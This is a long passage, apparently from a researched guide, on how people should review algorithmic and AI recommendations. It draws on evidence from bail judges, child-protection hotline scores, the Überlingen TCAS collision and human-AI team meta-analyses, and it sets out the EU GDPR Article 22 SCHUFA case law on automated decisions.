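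None of these warnings described the kinds of samples the AI got wrong. In the first experiment, students who were not given the AI's error rate estimated it at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed its wrong advice more than the other groups did. Someone who knows only that one recommendation in six is wrong must either check all of them or guess which to check. If people had been warned that the AI fails on samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells, they would have known which samples to check.

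Evidence on such specific warnings is limited. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested an assistant that told people about its strengths and weaknesses. This made people more likely to follow it when it was right, but when it was wrong, they did not resist it significantly better than people who saw only how confident it was. People were also more likely to follow wrong advice when the assistant was overconfident, so a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate.

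For the plant, a useful warning might be that the flood model has no data from after the upstream marsh was drained. It should appear beside the estimates it affects, because people soon click past a general notice on every screen. The result from *AI Watchdog* gives some support for showing the warning at that point. Somebody also has to find out where the system fails, which may take years for rare events.

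### Why explanations can backfire

Unlike a warning, an explanation seems to give the decision-maker a way to judge the recommendation in the case at hand. Matschak's experiment also tested explanations. About half of the 200 participants saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer, and the rest saw only the answer.

The explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer, which had two opposing effects. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI clearer changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and people who did either changed more right answers to wrong ones.

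The researchers measured the strength of each link with a path coefficient, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its total strength:

- through trust: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
- through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217
- directly: −0.255

The sum is 0.173, so greater clarity went with more harmful changes overall.

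The experiment does not prove that explanations did harm. The researchers randomised who saw an explanation but not how clear people found the AI, and they measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people. The results show no sign that explanations helped, and they suggest a plausible reason why they might not have.

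Better evidence of harm comes from a study of people doing a real job. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to UMass, which hosted a seminar on the work, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 judgements on 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

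*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, an abstract by the same team, reports that both AI groups outperformed the group without AI. The explanations made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. In the team's most recent account, however, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not.

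The later account attributes this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person rejects bad advice. Screeners who read the explanations were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject an entry, including entries that an independent expert panel would have put through. The researchers argue that persuasive text replaced checking. A language model can write a fluent case for a recommendation without describing how it reached that recommendation. The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard because experts can be wrong about which projects will succeed, but it was independent of the AI.

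*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study in which people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on features, and 70.9% with one that predicted what would happen. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

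When a system explains its advice only on request, some people prefer not to see the explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acted as lending officers. They often declined to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender. They were most likely to decline when their bonuses depended on repayment.

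### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out from scratch. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions.

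An explanation can make a recommendation worth checking by lowering the cost of the check. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is wrong and an uncaught mistake costs $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000 per recommendation, so redoing the whole analysis for $5,000 is not worthwhile. If an explanation makes a $200 check possible, the check is worthwhile as long as it catches more than one mistake in ten.

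The car explanations do not meet this condition. A person who learns that mileage pushed the AI towards "below $15,000" knows something about the AI but still has no easy way to find out what the car is worth. The written case for rejecting a health project has a similar weakness if a screener could test it only by researching the project.

A good explanation directs the decision-maker to evidence outside the system, preferably the evidence that could reverse the ranking. At the plant, the system could show that its flood estimate rests on two floods in 100 years, with their dates and a link to the records. The manager could check this in minutes, and might find that the records omit a third flood, which would raise the estimate from 2% to 3% and make the wall cheaper than raising the electrics. A chart showing that rainfall contributed 40% of the estimate would be little use to the manager.

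### Assistants that question or extend a person's reasoning

If a fluent recommendation discourages checking, an assistant could ask questions or comment on the person's own reasoning instead. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested an assistant that asks questions. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results from 3,793 adults in the UK and US, who answered questions designed to trigger well-known errors of judgement.

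One group worked without AI. A second could consult an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. A third, labelled "Shown", had to send the assistant at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but its assistant had instructions to ask questions rather than give answers.

The sunk-cost question was about a club that had booked a hotel room for a meeting, with a non-refundable payment of either $300 or $30, before a library offered a better room free. The payment is lost either way, so its size should not affect the choice. Without AI, the share of people who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher after the larger payment. In the "Shown" group, the gap was 16 points. The table gives this result with three others, and a smaller number means a smaller bias:

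| Question | What was measured | No AI | AI advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra share keeping the hotel after a large payment | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share abandoning the better taxi route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Shift in the median estimate of US births per day after seeing a high random number instead of a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 |
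| Decoy | Drop in the share choosing a cheap subscription after the addition of an inferior, expensive one | about 10 points | about 30 points |

The decoy result shows how an assistant can identify a bias and still give bad advice. The assistant recognised the inferior subscription as a decoy meant to make another expensive one look attractive. It then compared the two expensive subscriptions and called the one that the decoy favoured the most logical choice. The useless insurance policy similarly changed the plant's weighted ranking.

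The anchoring result may be weak evidence about judgement, because an assistant that knows the number of births can supply it. More generally, people did better where the assistant gave them a good answer. The questioning assistant produced a significant change only on a moral dilemma, where it made people's answers to two versions more consistent. BIT also gave everyone two more questions without AI and found no significant difference in bias between the groups, so there was no sign that people carried any benefit from the advice over to decisions they made alone.

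Many people dropped out. The share who finished was 94% without AI, 83% with the optional assistant, 70% when people had to use the assistant, and 65% when it only asked questions. Those who finished differed from those who left in age, employment and income. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The dropout rates also matter for design, because staff who can't leave a tedious assistant may answer its questions carelessly just to reach the next screen.

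An assistant can also respond to reasoning the person has already written down. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people adjust an investment portfolio for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds. With the other, people had to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and the assistant then inserted its comments into their text in bold.

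The commenting assistant fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while the recommending assistant took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. People were evenly split on which they preferred overall. With only 21 people, the difference in portfolios is encouraging at most. A practical advantage of commenting is that it addresses the person's own reasons, so they can see which part of the plan each comment would change.

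In some jobs, people mainly need help gathering information. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which pilots chose an alternative airport. One assistant displayed constraints at nearby airports throughout the task, and another recommended an airport. The first led to less over-reliance, and pilots accepted it more readily. Combining the two made decisions faster.

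### Checks after the recommendation

The remaining methods apply once the decision-maker has seen the recommendation and is about to act. They are common sense and may well work, but direct evidence for them is scarce.

*A second reader* is another person who judges the same case. If one reader accepts a wrong recommendation 30% of the time, two readers will both accept it only 9% of the time, provided they judge independently. Two people who see the same persuasive recommendation are not independent, and the student pairs in Skitka's flight simulation made no fewer errors than students working alone. The second reader should therefore receive the case file without the recommendation or the first reader's answer.

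Having a second person read every case can double the staff time, so most organisations will do this only for some cases. It is better to choose those cases by how serious a mistake would be, and add a random sample of the rest, than to choose only overrides. If only overrides get a second reading, nobody rechecks the wrong recommendations that the first reader accepted, and agreeing with the system becomes the quickest way to finish.

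Requiring a written reason only for overrides may push people towards accepting the advice. The data-labelling trial suggests that extra work for disagreeing has this effect. Decision-makers should write a reason of about the same length whether they accept or override. Matschak and colleagues propose that people justify accepting advice that changes their first answer, but they did not test this.

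A manager's written reason for a decision should name a fact about the case. A reviewer can see what the manager did, and check it, if the reason is "I checked the dates of both floods and the marsh has not changed since", but learns nothing about the case from "I agree with the model". Written reasons tend to become stock phrases, and a language model can now produce a convincing one in seconds, so somebody has to read a sample and ask the managers about them.

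All the other methods work only if the decision-maker has enough time for each case. A loan officer with 300 applications to review in an eight-hour day without breaks has 96 seconds for each. If forming an independent view takes six minutes, the officer can properly review only 80. The other 220 need more staff or an open decision to let the system handle them, because a quick human approval would only make it look as if someone had judged them.

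Trials of time pressure have had conflicting results, so they do not provide a standard number of minutes per case. An organisation can instead time experienced staff on a sample of cases without the system and use the result to set workloads. Locking the "approve" button for six minutes would be a poor substitute, since people can spend the time on something else.

### A procedure for one decision

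For a decision as costly and hard to reverse as the plant's flood defence, these methods fit together in the order below. No trial has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Set aside as much time as the decision would need without the system. | Judgement |
| 2. Read the evidence, then write down an answer, the reason for it and what would change it. | Trials with mixed results: cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in 2021 but added nothing in *AI Watchdog* |
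| 3. Read a warning about where the system fails on cases like this one. | Trials with mixed results for warnings in general; judgement for naming the weak spot |
| 4. Open the recommendation and check the one or two facts most likely to reverse it. | Maze trials for making checks cheap; judgement for the choice of facts |
| 5. Ask an assistant to comment on the written reasoning and point out gaps. | One small trial, by Reicherts and colleagues |
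| 6. Decide, and write a reason of equal length for accepting or overriding. | Judgement, with indirect support from the data-labelling trial |
| 7. Before acting, have a second person judge the case without seeing the recommendation or the first answer. | Judgement |

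## Who should have the final say

Every step of that procedure assumes that a person should make the final decision. This assumption can be defended on grounds of *accuracy* or *legitimacy*. The accuracy argument is that decisions turn out better when a person can overrule the system. The legitimacy argument is that an organisation owes it to the people its decisions affect to have a person decide, even if the results are no better. Counting errors can refute only the accuracy argument, but it can also show how many extra mistakes an organisation accepts for the sake of legitimacy.

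### Reasons about accuracy

The usual argument for giving a person the final say is that they have information the system lacks. Designers choose a system's inputs in advance, and no list of inputs can cover every fact that might matter later. Someone who has all the system's inputs plus one more relevant fact should do at least as well as the system, because they can copy its answer whenever the extra fact makes no difference.

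But people don't always use extra facts well. They have to recognise which ones matter and how much, and a vivid but irrelevant detail can seem as useful as an important one. An organisation can also enter many of these facts into the system. The argument is therefore weak for facts that come up every week, which should be in the system already, and strongest for facts that nobody expected, such as a plan to leave the riverside site in two years.

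Another argument is that a faulty system repeats its error in every case. If 50 loan officers judge flood risk for themselves, some will be too cautious and others too relaxed. A bank whose only model underestimates that risk will make the same mistake on every riverside loan, and a single flood will cause all the losses at once.

The officers protect the bank only if they judge independently, and 50 people who start from the same score may all err in the same direction. A single fault in the system is also easier to correct than 50 people's habits, once somebody finds it. A central check against outcomes would find it quickly for daily forecasts, but flood outcomes may take decades, so independent judgement is worth more for floods.

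### Reasons about legitimacy

Choosing among risks means weighing values. The three ranking rules put the plant's four plans in different orders using the same figures, and an owner cannot determine from data alone how much to pay to avoid ruin. Staff and neighbours also bear the consequences, so they can reasonably insist that a person with authority make that choice rather than leave it to a default setting.

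This is a good argument for people choosing the weights and thresholds, but it doesn't follow that they must decide each case. A bank's board can decide once how much default risk to accept, and software can then apply that limit to every applicant. If each officer weighs the values separately, an applicant's chances may depend on which officer reviews the application. The argument for having people judge each case is stronger where nobody can write the values down beforehand, as when a plant's managers have to weigh money against the safety of their staff.

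A person must also be accountable for the result, because a program can't pay damages, lose its job or apologise. If no one is accountable for a bad decision, the people it harmed have nobody to turn to, and nobody has much reason to prevent the next one.

Accountability doesn't necessarily improve decisions, though. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied American bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Defendants' misconduct rate hardly changed, and the judges went back to their usual practice soon after the election. Elections are a crude form of accountability, and a careful review of each judge's reasons might work better.

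A recommendation can also weaken the responsibility that leaving a decision to a human is supposed to ensure. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), describing this research in *Who decides?*, notes that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation has less to fear if the decision goes wrong.

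People affected by a decision are owed a reason for it. Someone refused a loan or held in jail can fairly ask why, offer facts in their favor, and expect somebody to consider them. A printout of the factors in a score is not enough, because nobody has considered their response.

Having a human make the decision doesn't guarantee that the person affected will be heard. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a city where bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. The algorithm in the same courts used a simple points system for factors such as age and earlier convictions, which a defence lawyer could have checked line by line. People are owed an explanation and a chance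 to dispute the decision, and an organisation can provide or deny both whether a person or an algorithm makes the first decision.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

That city, in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, also provides some of the best evidence on whether overrides improve accuracy. Its bail judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Software gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

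A judge who releases more defendants will see more misconduct simply because more defendants are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. This tests only the prediction about which defendants to detain and sets aside the value judgement about how many.

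The other problem is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the defendants before a strict judge resembled those before a lenient one. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used those judges' records, and the trend from stricter to more lenient judges, to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved if released.

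On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to recorded aggravating factors. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for serious violence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they attached far more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance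 abuse and financial resources. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar amounts of experience.

Extra information helped about one judge in ten and hurt most of the others. This result depends on the estimates for detained defendants, though several ways of making them produced similar results. It also comes from one city, where judges made quick decisions with a narrow legal aim, so it is weaker evidence about a manager who spends three months on a flood defence.

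Results from other fields are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the medical guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people. They may do so because they know more, although the finding doesn't prove that their choices are better.

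### Call workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, led to a more favourable result. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using government records to predict harm to the child. Reports with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home were also labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

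Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. This created an experiment that no one could ethically have arranged with real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57% of those given the label by mistake. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the investigated families offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently recognised need that the displayed scores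 understated.

The workers still investigated most of the reports that the tool had flagged by mistake. The study's "correct" score is also only what the tool would have produced without the fault, and that score can be wrong about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore show that people can catch a malfunction, but not that they predict better than a working model.

This may explain much of the contrast with the bail judges. A person can find signs that a record is missing, but a poor forecast of someone's behaviour looks much like a good one. The call workers had also heard the call, could open the full records and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. The judges relied mostly on the report that contained the recommendation.

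The Allegheny case also supports the argument about repeated errors, although the workers who limited the harm in individual cases did not necessarily find the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original records. An organisation could also notice such a fault by counting overrides for each type of case.

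### What people and AI achieve together

Individual cases like these could be unusual, so larger samples help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The same team has since built a version that AI agents keep up to date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

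Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people and AI together did better than the comparison.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

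AI help therefore usually improves people's performance, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one of the experiments, for example, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This weakens the case for giving people the final say, because organisations usually adopt a system when it outperforms their staff, and staff overrides then tend to reduce accuracy.

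The "better of the two" is a demanding standard. A firm may not know in advance whether people or the system would do better alone, and it may have legal or ethical reasons not to let the system decide alone. In either case, it needs the comparison with people alone, which favours using the system. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis included a test of AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues audited their automated pipeline with small samples, so undetected mistakes may remain.

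The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. It also found that AI help improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Both 2026 findings come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, so dividing the work or adding an explanation may not have caused the improvement.

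### Two instructions in the same minute

In these studies, one person's override affects only one case. When one person's decision has to fit with another's, who has the final say needs to be settled before an emergency begins.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the other aircraft and gives the two crews opposite instructions. With less than a minute left, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

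According to Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and he could not have known what TCAS was advising. Either instruction might have saved both aircraft if everyone had followed it, so it would be too simple to conclude that TCAS was right and the controller wrong. The danger arose because there were two authorities and a crew could reasonably obey either.

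The rules did not settle whether the controller or TCAS took precedence. Learmount, reporting on the accident, found that Russian authorities gave the controller precedence, while practice in western Europe and North America favoured TCAS. Even so, pilots from several western airlines told him they would probably have done what the Russian crew did.

The system isn't designed for crews to decide case by case whether to follow it. According to the BFU's report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the system "provides only one procedure", which is to follow the instruction. The airlines' association IATA now advises crews to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. That exception keeps a person in command, but it isn't an invitation to weigh up the advice.

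Crews do not always follow the instructions. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of the instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew did not respond sufficiently or flew the opposite way. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, acknowledged that its data could not show directly whether this made flying less safe. Airbus now offers functions that help crews fly the manoeuvre correctly and that reduce the number of alerts in busy airspace.

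### The break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when human review makes decisions more accurate than the system alone. Review gains something each time a person corrects a wrong recommendation, and loses something each time a person replaces a right one with a mistake. If all mistakes are equally bad, review helps when

share wrong × share of errors caught > share right × share of good advice overridden

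As a system improves, its reviewers have to become much more selective about when they overrule it. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, the reviewer fixes 40 recommendations. That gain disappears if the reviewer also spoils 40 of the 900 good ones, or 4.4%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer fixes eight, and the gain disappears if the reviewer spoils eight of the 980 good ones, or 0.8%.

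When the stakes are equal, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. An override is right only if the new decision is correct, so a reviewer who notices a bad recommendation but replaces it with another bad option gains nothing.

Errors are seldom equally harmful. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that in Allegheny County, a needless investigation burdens a family, but a missed danger can lead to a child's death. We can account for this by multiplying the left side of the rule by B, the harm that a correct override prevents, and the right side by H, the harm that a mistaken override causes. Review then helps when more than H/(B + H) of the overrides are right.

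Suppose, for illustration, that a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless investigation. A worker who adds investigations against the tool's advice then does more good than harm if at least one in 20 proves necessary, but a worker who cancels recommended investigations has to be right about 95% of the time. This is a good reason to make canceling an investigation harder than adding one, which the county does by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case. However, the county can carry out only so many investigations, so a needless one may displace one that a child needs.

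Review also takes time. If a reviewer corrects eight errors in 1,000 cases but wrongly overrides three good recommendations, the net gain of five fewer errors has to justify the staff time. An organisation also needs to measure these rates, because it is likely to overestimate its own staff if it guesses.

### The human as a shield

The legitimacy arguments fail if the human decision is only nominal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents and argues that such policies make matters worse. They reassure the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use, although people can rarely be relied on to catch its errors. They also shift the blame from the officials who bought the system and the firms that sold it to the employee who uses it.

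His clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched the wrong man. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to use a tool with that error rate.

Green concludes that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they would trust it only with frequent overrides. This is persuasive for a system that is often wrong, but less so for a good system that will occasionally fail in ways nobody predicted, as the Allegheny tool did. Testing can't remove every such fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as the main reason to let people override the system. Green accepts that better methods could improve human review somewhat, but doubts that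 they could make it reliable enough to justify using a bad system.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives the name *moral crumple zone* to a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the expense of the person's.

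One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing into the system. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading the operators used was misleading. Managers had also not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters. Even so, newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error.

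The Überlingen controller was in a similar position, working alone at two workstations during maintenance that had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. His colleague was on a long break, a practice managers had tolerated for years. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four of the air traffic company's managers.

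These cases show that responsibility should match control, not that nobody should have the final say. A decision-maker can fairly be held responsible for ignoring evidence they were given if they had time to read it and real authority to disagree. A named senior manager should be responsible for the choice of system, its thresholds, the staffing and any faults already reported. Removing the human reviewer would not make that manager more accountable.

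### When the skill fades

Keeping a person in charge also assumes that the person stays able to do the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails. But stepping in requires skills they no longer practise, and they usually have to do it in the hardest conditions. Green extends her argument to algorithms. An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then expects the same staff to check its predictions.

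The Allegheny workers had practice working without a score before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who had always worked with one would do as well.

Practice can reduce this problem. Staff can decide a small share of current cases unaided, but this can add errors. If the system is right 90% of the time and an employee 80%, deciding 50 of every 1,000 cases unaided will add about five errors. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids these errors and shows people how well they judged. This works better for loan decisions than for floods, because few plants have many past floods to learn from. Practice may keep people as good as they were, but it won't by itself make them better than a system that already outperformed them.

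### Choosing an arrangement

There are three main ways to divide the final say. The best choice depends on how much time there is, how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

| Arrangement | Time available | Stakes | Can a mistake be undone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case | Hours or more per case | High | Often not | Turns into routine approval when there are too many cases |
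| A person decides flagged cases; the system decides the rest | Enough for some cases | Mixed | Usually, for the unflagged cases | Misses errors that nothing flags |
| The system decides; people can appeal | Little, or very many cases | Low or moderate | Yes, and quickly | Corrects only the errors that someone notices and contests |

*Having a person decide every case* suits rare, high-stakes choices that involve values or unusual facts. It also meets any legal requirement that a human decide. But decisions may be considerably less accurate if the system is better than the person, as it was for most of the bail judges. An organisation that accepts lower accuracy for the sake of legitimacy should make sure it gets something in return, such as a proper hearing and a reason that the affected person can contest.

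*Flagging* directs human effort to the cases where it can help. Suppose the loan officer has 300 applications a day and time to review 80, and that 18 of the system's recommendations are wrong. Suppose also that the system uses its own measure of uncertainty to flag 80 cases, which contain 12 of those errors. Among the flagged cases, 15% of the recommendations are wrong, so an officer who catches 40% of the errors improves the results as long as they override fewer than 7.1% of the correct recommendations. Among the other 220 cases, the limit would be 1.1%. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a method of this kind for medical diagnosis that was more accurate than either the people or the machine alone.

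The system can't flag an error that it treats as an ordinary case. Allegheny's faulty queries produced low scores that looked normal, but workers noticed something was wrong. The system should therefore also flag cases that are unusual, have high stakes or lack data, and someone should review a random sample of the rest.

*Appeals* take up the least time of any arrangement, because people review only disputed cases. But an appeal comes after the harm, and Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for one. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because an applicant may complain about being wrongly refused by a bank but not about being wrongly approved. Similarly, nobody will appeal against a flood estimate that is too low until a flood happens.

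An organisation could also give the power to override only to people who use it well. The bail results lend this some support, but identifying the judges who did so required a difficult statistical analysis and an average of about 600 cases per judge. Years of experience and the rate of overrides would not have identified them. A large lender might collect enough cases to try this, but a plant with one manager could not.

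At the riverside plant, managers should choose the flood defence themselves, because they have months to decide, the choice involves values, and a wall is hard to remove. Software can decide which drains to inspect each week and refer uncertain cases to an engineer, since a poor choice can be corrected the following week. If the river rises at three in the morning, the pumps should start without waiting for approval. The night staff need a rule, written beforehand, for the few situations in which they should switch the pumps off.

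## What the law requires of the person who decides

When a decision affects someone's job, rights or access to credit, the law may require a human to take part in making it, and may define what counts as taking part. Most of these rules protect individuals, so they matter far more to a loan officer than to a manager choosing a flood defence.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This rule may apply to an advisory system even though a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) showed this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment,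 after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and sends this score to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

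Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, and the CJEU took them in turn:

1. *There is a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. *The decision rests solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from personal data, so this condition was met.
3. *The decision has legal or similarly significant effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. That was significant enough.

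The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. On this view, the decision about OQ was made when her score was produced, before anyone at the lender opened her file.

The court also had a practical reason. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had made none and owed OQ no explanation of its logic. The lender would owe her an explanation but generally could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

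The judgment did not outlaw credit scores. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions, whether or not the person objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Each exception comes with safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to put one's own side and to contest the result. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

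In a later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU held that the person affected can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

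### Following the system almost every time

The CJEU worried about a gap between two companies, which doesn't arise when a bank calculates its own scores and has its own officers approve them. But the bank can still fail the second condition. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

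Neither the guidelines nor the judgment gives a percentage at which following a system's output becomes routine. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the SCHUFA result depends on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. The result might be different for a lender whose officers treat low scores differently.

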